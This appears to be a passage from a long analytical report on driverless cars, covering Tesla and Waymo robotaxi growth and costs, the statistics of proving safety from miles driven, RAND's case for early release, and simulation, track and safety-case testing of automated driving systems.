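| 25 October | 3.6 million | about 530,000 |

This is very fast growth from a small base. Waymo was already driving more than 4 million miles a week in June (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*), and Tesla's best week in the table was about an eighth of that. More than two-thirds of Tesla's miles to 18 October were in Austin, and the three Florida cities together made up 5%.

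In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether that included supervised trips. If it didn't, Tesla must have averaged nearly 1.2 million miles a week since 25 October, more than double its pace in the last week of the table. That is possible because the fleet was growing quickly, but a change in what Tesla counts would also explain the increase. A smaller question is whether the total includes miles driven by remote operators. Tesla's method covers collisions in which a remote operator had taken control of the car, so remote driving does happen, and SAE would not call it automated.

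Tesla's fleet size can overstate how much its cars drive. It had 420 vehicles on the Texas register in early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and 1,507 by mid-November, more than Waymo had in the state. But the 970 registered on 25 October had averaged only about 540 miles each in the preceding week, while Waymo's cars were averaging roughly 1,000. Many of the Teslas were presumably parked. Shorter hours also kept their mileage down, since in September the service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. The Dallas service has run around the clock since 11 November.

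About half of the registered Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. They began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla has announced that they will start in Miami on 12 December.

Other companies are far behind, at least in America. Zoox and Motional are expanding, and Uber, which buys its driving technology from partners, wants 700 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). These American counts exclude Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go, so they understate how much driverless driving there is worldwide.

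### Driverless cars for private buyers

Private buyers have had fewer choices lately because Mercedes paused its level 3 system and BMW left its own out of the new 7 Series. Tesla is trying to skip level 3. In November it began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with the first deliveries due in December and concentrated in Austin (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

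The car costs $29,990 before tax, and buyers must also pay $299 a month for the software, which brings the total to about $48,000 over five years. That is still much less than one would expect, given that carmakers told S&P Global Mobility that level 4 would add five figures to a car's price. But Tesla chose this price for a handful of invited customers, so it is weak evidence of what the car costs to make.

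The owner of a car without a steering wheel can't take over the driving, so the car has to be at least level 4. If Tesla delivers, a private person will own a car that does all its own driving, which most of the forecasts expected in the 2030s. It would still not be the car that people imagined in 2012, because it seats only two and its owner can't drive it where the software can't. Tesla expects to sell few Cybercabs to private buyers at first and to keep most of them in its own taxi fleet.

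### What holds expansion back

A lack of money for vehicles doesn't seem to be the main limit on Waymo's growth. It raised $16 billion from investors early in 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The loan alone comes to about $310,000 for each of the 16,000 cars it reportedly wants to add. Uber's budget is a worse guide to vehicle costs, because the company plans to spend $10 billion on the way to 2,000 robotaxis. That would be $5 million a car, so most of the money must be going to something else.

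Running costs are a harder problem, and empty driving raises them. If a robotaxi costs 50 cents a mile to run and 41.1% of its miles are empty, each mile with a passenger costs 85 cents. At 47.9% it costs 96 cents, so Waymo's extra empty miles in California would have raised the cost of each passenger mile by 13%, excluding depot costs. The 50 cents is only an illustration, and Hagenmaier and colleagues found operating costs many times higher in some markets.

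Waymo's California filing lists 161,824 stops in three months at which its remote staff helped a car. That is about one every 200 miles, or 73 an hour across the state. If each took five minutes, about six people would be busy at an average moment, for roughly 2,100 cars. That is far fewer than one assistant per twenty cars, a ratio that would make a large fleet unaffordable.

However, the average understates how much help the system needs. Waymo also has to staff for bad hours, as the San Francisco power cut showed, and the filing may leave out help given to cars that kept moving. The amount of help needed per mile also stayed flat from one quarter to the next, so driving ten times as many miles with the same software would take about ten times as much help. This includes miles driven without passengers, since empty cars can get stuck just as easily.

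Cars also need charging, cleaning and repair. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) lists depot staff and remote operators among the things Waymo must add as it grows. According to the same article, Hyundai intends to build tens of thousands of robotaxis for Waymo. For now, Waymo's newer vehicles are Ojais, built by the Chinese brand Zeekr, which exposes Waymo to American tariffs and politics. Tesla, which makes the Cybercab in Texas, is not exposed in the same way. Tesla also plans a building near Berlin to make up to a million Cybercabs a year, but not before 2029.

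Legal permission may matter most to how fast driverless services grow. World Journal, citing Bloomberg, reported that Waymo can map a city and start charging for rides within months in some places, but that it may move more slowly where no law covers robotaxis. Tesla's driverless cars are all in Texas and Florida, which have few restrictions. In California, by contrast, state agencies changed what they allowed twice in 2026. In August, regulators approved a large expansion, and the area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18. Three months later, another state agency withdrew permission to use the freeways that connect them.

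### Many cities, few miles

The availability of driverless services has grown quickly. At the start of September, Waymo was carrying passengers in parts of six of the nine most populous American cities, all except New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. Two years earlier, it was in two of them.

A growth curve like this is good evidence that a company can open in one city after another and find customers there, but it is little help in predicting where growth will end. In its early years, a service that will level off at a million rides a week can look identical to one that will reach a hundred million. Waymo's growth has slowed noticeably in 2026, and nobody can yet tell whether this reflects temporary freeway problems over the summer or the start of a plateau.

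Waymo's share of the miles driven in the United States has barely grown. At 4 million miles a week, it drives about 0.2 billion a year, or 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion that Americans drive. Its mileage could double seven more times and still be less than 1% of the total. Its share is higher in its established markets. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, a share of 0.02%. If people there still drive about 55 billion miles a year, Waymo's share had risen to a little under 0.4% by the spring of 2026.

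## How much driving it takes to prove safety, and what waiting costs

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Whether that is enough to judge their safety depends on how much harm human drivers would have done over the same distance, not on the tiny fraction of American driving it represents. At the national rates used below, human drivers would have injured about 200 people and killed about three.

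### The rule of three

Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process. Driverless Future, a blog about the industry, explains that this model assumes crashes are independent, random events that happen at a constant rate. If the rate is λ deaths per mile, a fleet that drives *n* miles will have λ*n* deaths on average, and its chance of having none is e^(−λ*n*).

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven as its human benchmark. At that rate, a self-driving fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 34% chance (e^(−1.09)) of driving 100 million miles without a death.

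A longer clean record is harder to get by luck. To find a 95% upper bound on the rate, one looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a fleet has no events in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on its event rate is about 3/*n*. A fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to bring that bound down to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock get the same number from a slightly different formula, which treats each mile as a separate pass-or-fail trial.

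The 95% confidence level means that if the car's fatality rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the required distance to 64 million miles. Requiring 99% would raise it to 422 million.

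In 2016, driving even 275 million test miles looked impractical, because 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The benchmark also includes motorcycles, trucks and freeways, so it is only a rough guide for a city taxi.

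### Showing that a car is better than a person

Driving 275 million miles without a death supports the claim that a car is no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring its death rate precisely takes far more miles. The random error in a count is roughly the count's square root, so estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

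Proving a modest improvement takes a similar distance. Suppose the cars are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The gap between their death toll and that of human drivers grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the random error grows only with the square root of the miles, so the gap eventually becomes detectable. Kalra and Paddock calculate that after 5 billion miles a test would have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance (the test's power) to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion.

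The revised edition, published in a journal that September and also called *Driving to safety* (2016), gives the same figures. They are sound for small improvements but unreliable for large ones, because the formula relies on an approximation that needs more than about 30 deaths. The last column of this table uses Poisson probabilities without the approximation.

| True improvement on the human death rate | Miles needed, by Kalra and Paddock's formula | Miles needed, by direct calculation |
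|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | about 223 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion | about 55 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 75% | 250 million | 710 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

The formula's last two figures can't be right, since even a car with a perfect record would have to drive 275 million miles. Test driving is still impractical with the corrected figures, but the distance required depends heavily on how much safer the car is. Showing that a car is 90% safer than human drivers takes less than a hundredth of the miles needed for a car that is 10% safer.

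Regulators could also use an easier test that Kalra and Paddock mention, a non-inferiority test, which only has to show that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than some small margin. If the margin were 20% and the cars were really 20% safer, the gap to detect would double, and their formula would give 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

### Injuries before deaths

Since precision depends on the number of events, a fleet can settle questions about common events first. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, so injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths and take about one-seventieth of the driving. Kalra and Paddock's results are:

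| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take about nine months to drive the 161 million miles and more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it could reach 11 billion in about six years. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately, and it combines them with serious injuries.

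When a few hundred million driverless miles are compared with the trillions that humans drive, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group. Waymo correctly makes this point in reply to people who object that so few miles can't mean much. It found that its confidence interval barely changed once the human side had more than 100 million miles. But a narrow interval only accounts for chance, and doesn't make the two groups comparable.

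Human and driverless crash rates are harder to compare for minor crashes than for deaths, because police record nearly every death but many people never report a scraped door. Kalra and Paddock put the human crash rate at 190 per 100 million miles in police reports and 382 after adjusting for unreported crashes. A driverless fleet that reported every crash and had 190 per 100 million miles would seem only as safe as human drivers if compared with the police figure, when its crash rate was actually about half the adjusted human rate.

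Injuries are also an imperfect guide to deaths. If a car cuts injuries by 80%, it will probably cut deaths too, since many of the same crashes cause both. For deaths to stay level, its injury crashes would have to be five times as lethal as those of human drivers. But a car that drove very well in town traffic and occasionally failed to see a stationary lorry at 70 mph could cut deaths by less than it cuts injuries.

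### Which miles count

The calculations assume that the car never changes. In the journal edition, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will improve their cars during years of testing, so proving safety may take even more miles.

Suppose an old version of the software drove 250 million miles without a death, and a new version has driven 25 million, also without a death. The upper bound on the new version's death rate, based only on its own miles, is 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. Adding the old version's miles lowers the bound to 1.09, but this is valid only if the new version is no deadlier than the old one, and the old miles can't confirm that.

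Without that assumption, pooling gives only an average across software versions. If a fleet drives 90% of its miles on software that causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and 10% on newer software that causes 2, the pooled rate is 0.65. The company could truthfully report 40% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers cause, even though its current software is almost twice as deadly as human drivers.

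Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, that most of the miles are recent anyway because the fleet has grown, and that researchers routinely pool data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Those are good reasons for pooling when measuring what Waymo's service has done for road safety so far, but they don't help much in deciding whether to release next month's software. Waymo says it uses a separate process for that decision.

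New cities raise the same problem. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.22. Waymo also reports none in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where the upper bound of 0.045 is far below the human benchmark of 0.15. Confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta therefore rests partly on its record in Los Angeles. Applying one city's record to another is reasonable where the streets and weather are similar, but riskier where they differ, as in Denver in January.

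A new vehicle can brake differently or have its sensors in different places, so miles in Waymo's Jaguars are weaker evidence about its Ojais. An analyst could count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction were one half, the 250 million old miles and 25 million new ones would count as 150 million, and the bound would be 2 per 100 million. But the analyst would have to choose the fraction by judgement, and the result depends heavily on it.

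Driving is never the only evidence of safety, either. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop one without taking many precautions. He and his colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car's safety.

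In a simplified case, a car is either as deadly as a human driver or ten times safer, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. That record is 2.7 times as likely if the car is the safer kind. Someone who gave the safer kind a 50% chance beforehand should now give it 73%. A sceptic who started at 10% should move to 23%, and an engineer who started at 90% should move to 96%. The sceptic and the engineer still disagree after seeing the same record, so much of the argument has to be about the evidence from before the car went on the road.

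### What RAND says about waiting

If proving safety takes billions of miles, and only a deployed fleet can drive that far, somebody has to decide without that proof whether to release the cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study, estimates the effects of waiting. It compares letting people buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

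In the underlying model, if total driving stays the same, the lives saved in a year are the deaths there would otherwise have been, multiplied by the driverless share of miles and by the cars' safety advantage. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Driverless cars that were 10% safer and drove 10% of the miles would have saved 370 of them, compared with over 26,000 if the cars were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles. So nearly all the benefit comes late, when the cars are much safer and widely used, and a small advantage or disadvantage at the start hardly affects the total.

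The full model also lets the user vary how much people travel, how fast ordinary cars get safer, and whether owners can upgrade their driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in most over the near term.

The article describes one pair of scenarios in detail. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, over 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives. The difference of 520,000 is at the top of the range Kalra gave the press. *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re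 Perfected, Report Says*, from Consumer Watchdog, quotes that range as "hundreds of thousands, up to half a million". RAND's example is therefore probably favourable to early release.

All 500 scenarios come from one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), states that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those numbers. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online version for the public, calls the forces involved "deeply uncertain".

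Kalra also had a possible conflict of interest. Her husband had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and by 2017 he was president of Nuro, another company in the field. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the work. The earlier report's finding that proving safety could take billions of miles of driving was inconvenient for Google.

### Whether deployment makes the cars better

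RAND attributes its result to cars learning from experience on the road, so that the more they drive, the faster they improve. A simplified version of the model can test how much the result depends on this. It holds deaths without driverless cars at 37,000 a year and assumes adoption and safety rise linearly. The totals are lower than RAND's, whose first scenario has travel growing, but the ratio between early release and waiting is almost the same.

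| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Release in 2020, 90% safer only by 2040 | 760,000 |
| Release in 2020, no improvement until 2040, then 90% safer at once | 680,000 |
| Release in 2020, never more than 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Release in 2020, public backlash bans the cars from 2025 to 2050 | 180,000 |
| Wait until 2040, 90% safer from the start | 400,000 |

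Faster learning adds very little to the advantage of early release. Early release is still better even if engineers learn nothing from 20 years of deployment, because by 2040 the cars already drive 40% of all miles and only need better software. That head start depends on an update making a car sold in 2025 as safe as a new one. If the old cars lack the sensors or computing power, their owners will have to replace them first.

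Deployment and learning are linked, but more loosely than RAND suggests. Waymo needed a large fleet to discover its school-bus fault, but the discovery didn't lead its engineers to every cause. Developers can also gather miles with a human driver still in the car, as Tesla's FSD customers do every day. However, when the driver takes over in time, engineers can't be sure what the car would have done.

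The 20-year wait accounts for many more of the deaths in RAND's example. In the simplified model, delaying the whole path by one year leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070. A regulator who asks for two more years of evidence therefore risks roughly a tenth of the deaths that RAND's example attributes to caution, and fewer if sales later catch up. Waymo cites the RAND study to explain why cities shouldn't wait for perfect cars. The study supports that argument well, but it is a weak answer to a city that wants another year of data.

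Early release also has a problem that appears only when RAND's two reports are read together. The policy would release cars once they are 10% safer, but showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes more than 50 billion miles of driving, and even showing that reduction in injuries takes about 720 million. A regulator with less evidence could easily approve a car that was 10% worse. RAND quotes Kalra conceding that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

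### Who takes the risk

Driverless cars could reduce total deaths while increasing deaths in some groups. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 80 people in cars and 20 on foot each year, and driverless cars would kill 60 and 30. The total falls by 10%, but walking becomes 50% more dangerous, and pedestrians, unlike passengers, didn't choose to use driverless cars. A regulator could require that no group be worse off, but checking each group separately would take more miles of driving because each group has fewer deaths to compare.

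*AI vs. Human Drivers*, published by the security expert Schneier in December 2025, contrasts two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon had argued in the New York Times that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached that point. A co-author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence* replied in effect that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths, and that a drug company can't excuse the deaths by saying that people die of cancer anyway.

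Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that this misunderstands clinical trials. Patients die in cancer trials, and the trials test whether more die with the drug than without it. The readers are right about how to compare the deaths, but trial patients sign a consent form, and a cyclist beside a robotaxi hasn't. The usual reply is that nobody consents to drunk drivers either. That is true, so no kind of traffic could meet a demand for everyone's consent. There is still a fair case for asking more of a company that introduces a new risk for profit, such as publishing its crashes and compensating the people it hurts.

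Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that even if the cars prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent deaths. Waymo answers that it spends private money and that society can do both. Waymo is right that other measures, such as lower speed limits, are no reason to ban its cars. But with those measures in place, waiting for driverless cars would lead to fewer deaths, because some of the deaths the cars could prevent would already have been prevented.

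RAND takes backlash more seriously than any other objection to early release. In the table above, a backlash makes early release much worse than waiting, when it would otherwise be better. RAND quotes Kalra as saying that a crash by even a relatively safe car could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right time for release is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. So far the damage has been narrower than she feared. The Cruise accident ended that company's service, but the industry kept growing.

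### Safer than which driver

The "average driver" in these comparisons includes drunk, exhausted and distracted people, who cause far more than their share of deaths, so the average doesn't describe a typical driver. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, though the categories overlap and involvement doesn't prove cause.

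As an illustration, if sober and attentive drivers covered 95% of the miles and accounted for half of the deaths, their death rate per mile would be 53% of the average. A car that was 10% safer than average would then be about 70% deadlier than they are. Whether such cars saved lives would depend on who switched to them, since they would reduce the risk when they replaced drunk drivers and increase it when they replaced careful ones.

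The average human driver is still the right benchmark for measuring how a fleet has changed the number of deaths, provided its customers would otherwise have driven, or been driven, about as safely as average. But it is a poor standard for deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road. The average includes drunk drivers, and we don't license people for being slightly better than that. A company can also choose when to launch, so it has less excuse for unsafe driving than a tired parent who has to drive.

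A stricter benchmark is harder to apply to crash records. Waymo explains that there is no reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In its tests, Waymo instead compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Another possible benchmark is people in the newest cars, who make fewer insurance claims than drivers in general. Stricter benchmarks also require more driving, since halving the benchmark death rate doubles the miles that must be driven without a death, from 275 million to 550 million.

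Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The numbers support this over both a long ban and a mass launch. A thousand taxis driving 52,000 miles each would cover 52 million miles a year. Human drivers covering the same distance would injure about 40 people a year and kill about one every two years. If the taxis were twice as dangerous, three months of injury reports would probably reveal it, and by then they would have caused, on average, far less than one extra death. A million taxis would cause about 140 extra deaths in the same three months.

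## Tests and safety cases before release

Even a small trial of driverless taxis puts the public at some risk. Before starting one, developers can collect a good deal of evidence in simulation, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. Each method can miss problems, so engineers use each one partly to check the others.

### Simulation, tracks and supervised driving

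In a simulation, the driving software runs on ordinary computers and receives recorded or artificial sensor data. Engineers can test it against ten thousand simulated jaywalkers overnight without endangering anyone, but the accuracy of the results depends on how well the simulator imitates sensors, brakes and other people. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo tries to keep its simulator realistic. Most scenarios use sensor data recorded on a track, because these data include the noise that real sensors produce. The simulator also delays each part of the software by close to the longest time it takes in a moving car, so that the simulated car can't react faster than a real one.

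Track tests, unlike simulations, use real brakes and tyres. Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, and it wants the simulator to have produced at least as many collisions as the track does. Because the car may hit the targets, they are soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of Waymo's scenarios. Some situations can't be staged on a track because they are too fast to be safe or need a tram, and the tests cover only the dangers that their designers thought to include.

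On public roads, other people create dangers that nobody planned, but the test driver usually takes over before anyone can see what the car would have done. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened without each takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes both the predicted collisions and the real ones. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the 2019 totals as 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles. Most of these contacts were simulated, so the total depends on the simulator's predictions of what everyone would have done next. The total would be too low if simulated pedestrians jumped back more readily than real ones.

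Supervised driving is better at finding gaps in the other tests than at measuring safety. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers and found that its library of test scenarios had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a novel way. Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing cases, but it would need a new set of takeovers to tell whether the share of missing cases had fallen.

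### Making rare dangers common

Even in a simulator, most testing time is wasted on uneventful driving. Accelerated testing makes dangerous encounters more frequent, then adjusts the results to account for the higher frequency. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in 2% of those cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per 500,000 miles. If a tester makes the cut-ins 1,000 times as common, one happens every 10 miles. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, because the natural frequency of cut-ins per mile divided by the artificial one is 0.0001/0.1.

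| | Ordinary simulation | Accelerated simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Sharp cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimated crashes per million miles | 2 | 2 |

The tester gets the same estimate with a thousandth of the driving. But the weight is correct only if the assumed natural frequency is correct. If drivers actually cut in once every 5,000 miles, the true rate is 4 per million, twice the estimate.

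Dangers that the tester did not make more common cause a subtler problem. Suppose the car also hits a mattress on the road once every million miles. In 50,000 test miles it will probably hit none, and the estimate will stay at 2 crashes per million miles although the true rate is now 3. In roughly one test in twenty it will hit one. That crash gets a weight of about 1.1, because the test contains slightly fewer ordinary miles than real driving does, and the estimate rises to 24 per million. Nearly every test therefore gives a wrong answer, even though the estimates are correct on average over many tests, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased".

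Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed a method of this kind that works moment by moment. Their program finds the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. It calculates the weight by multiplying the ratios of natural to artificial probability over the whole episode. It judges which moments are dangerous by using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car under test. The method should therefore be good at amplifying situations in which a person might crash, but less good with failures peculiar to software, which are more like the case of the mattress.

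### The Michigan tests

In October 2026 the group published results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system that many researchers use. They ran two black-box tests on the software.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, chosen to include the collision types that account for 63.3% of crashes in the surrounding county. For each skill, the researchers built low-, medium- and high-risk cases, leaving out any that were trivial or impossible. For example, they based the cut-in cases on 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake. They ran all 783 cases three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

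Autoware passed the tests of six skills: responding to a cut-in, following another car, responding to a vehicle traveling in the same direction that drifts into its lane, yielding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight, some much more badly than others.

| Skill failed | Runs ending in a collision |
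|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Making a right turn | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 3% |

The pass mark is strict, and Autoware failed the unprotected left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs. In the hardest cut-in cases, a car has to brake harder than 99% of the recorded human drivers did. Liu and colleagues give no human score on the same cases, so the "6 of 14" result can't be used to compare Autoware with people. Autoware also sometimes passed without driving well. It overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, and needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

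The Driving Intelligence Test compares automated driving with human driving. It uses a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, with six signalised junctions, three roundabouts and traffic whose drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps with the accelerated method. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate for Michigan's human drivers, which is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or about one crash every 330,000 miles.

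Simulated human drivers crashed at almost exactly the real Michigan rate, partly because the researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to reproduce crash statistics. No plausible error in the human benchmark would explain Autoware's much higher crash rate. Even if official records missed half of all human crashes, Autoware's rate would still be 500 times too high. The researchers also gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so it did not have to recognise anything. A car that relied on its own cameras would probably do worse.

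The test also found that Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in at a particular angle. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had the right of way, even if another driver plainly wasn't going to stop.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows that a "level 4" system is not necessarily competent, and that outsiders can find serious faults without seeing any source code. It does not show that commercial robotaxis crash 1,000 times as often as people. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's. At Autoware's rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 12,000 crashes a week, whereas Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

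Testing a commercial car this thoroughly would be harder, because the simulation needs the car's software, which companies don't normally share. On the real Mcity track, the researchers tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, a version Tesla has since replaced. A dummy car turned left across its path, and a dummy child crossed the road, each on a robotic platform low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases at about 20 mph. If those had been a random sample of such encounters, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The researchers meant only to show that the procedure works on a real car.

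### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its model of an unimpaired, attentive driver NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). The model's reaction times come from recordings of people who were watching the road when something surprising happened. It then takes the best result from three manoeuvres (braking alone, swerving left or swerving right), whereas a real driver would have to choose one without knowing which would work best.

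Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. In each, another road user does something unexpected, such as jumping out of the back of a delivery truck. Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In every group, the software met the standard of having no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver. Because the standard applied to each group separately, good results in one couldn't make up for bad results in another.

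Scanlon and colleagues tested both drivers in a smaller study of 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, compared with 84% for the model. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better, but the model driver is a far better comparison than the people who actually crashed. In an earlier Waymo study of fatal crashes, the software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake and prevented 82% of the collisions. That study included only crashes that a human had failed to avoid, so it left out dangers that people handled well and the software might not have.

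The difficulty of the test depends largely on the choice of model driver. In Scanlon's study, the model driver starts at whatever speed Waymo's car was doing before the danger appeared. If the car approached a row of parked vans at 30 mph when a careful person would have slowed to 20, the model driver also starts at 30, and the comparison can't detect the mistake. A similar doubt applies to work on a proposed United Nations rule that would forbid "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates which collisions a skilled, attentive driver could prevent, but leaves the question of whether its model of that driver is appropriate to later work.

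Waymo's tests leave out broken sensors, which it examines separately, and any second collision that an evasive manoeuvre might cause. They also don't produce a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The tests cover only surprising behaviour by other people. School buses are expected to stop for children, so the tests were not designed to catch the cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin.

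### A short safety case

With this many partial tests, somebody has to explain why they add up to a safe car. A safety case is that explanation in writing, as a structured argument from evidence to a claim. At the top of Waymo's, as Waymo (2023) described its approach, is the claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Underneath are three kinds of hazard: architectural, behavioural and in-service operational. A much smaller case for an invented service, with 20 taxis on city streets limited to 30 mph, might look like this:

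| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the taxis pose no unreasonable risk on these streets | The three sub-claims below |
| **Architecture:** if a sensor, computer or brake fails, the car still stops safely | Engineers disable each part in turn on a track |
| **Behaviour:** the car avoids collisions at least as well as an attentive driver | 2,000 simulated conflicts and 100,000 supervised miles |
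| **Operation:** staff notice problems and can stop the fleet | Timed drills, including one with the phone network down |

A safety case is usually weakest in the steps between evidence and claim. Here, the 2,000 simulated conflicts support the second sub-claim only if the simulated car brakes like the real one. The company checked this with 70 track runs, but a reviewer might notice that all of them were on dry days.

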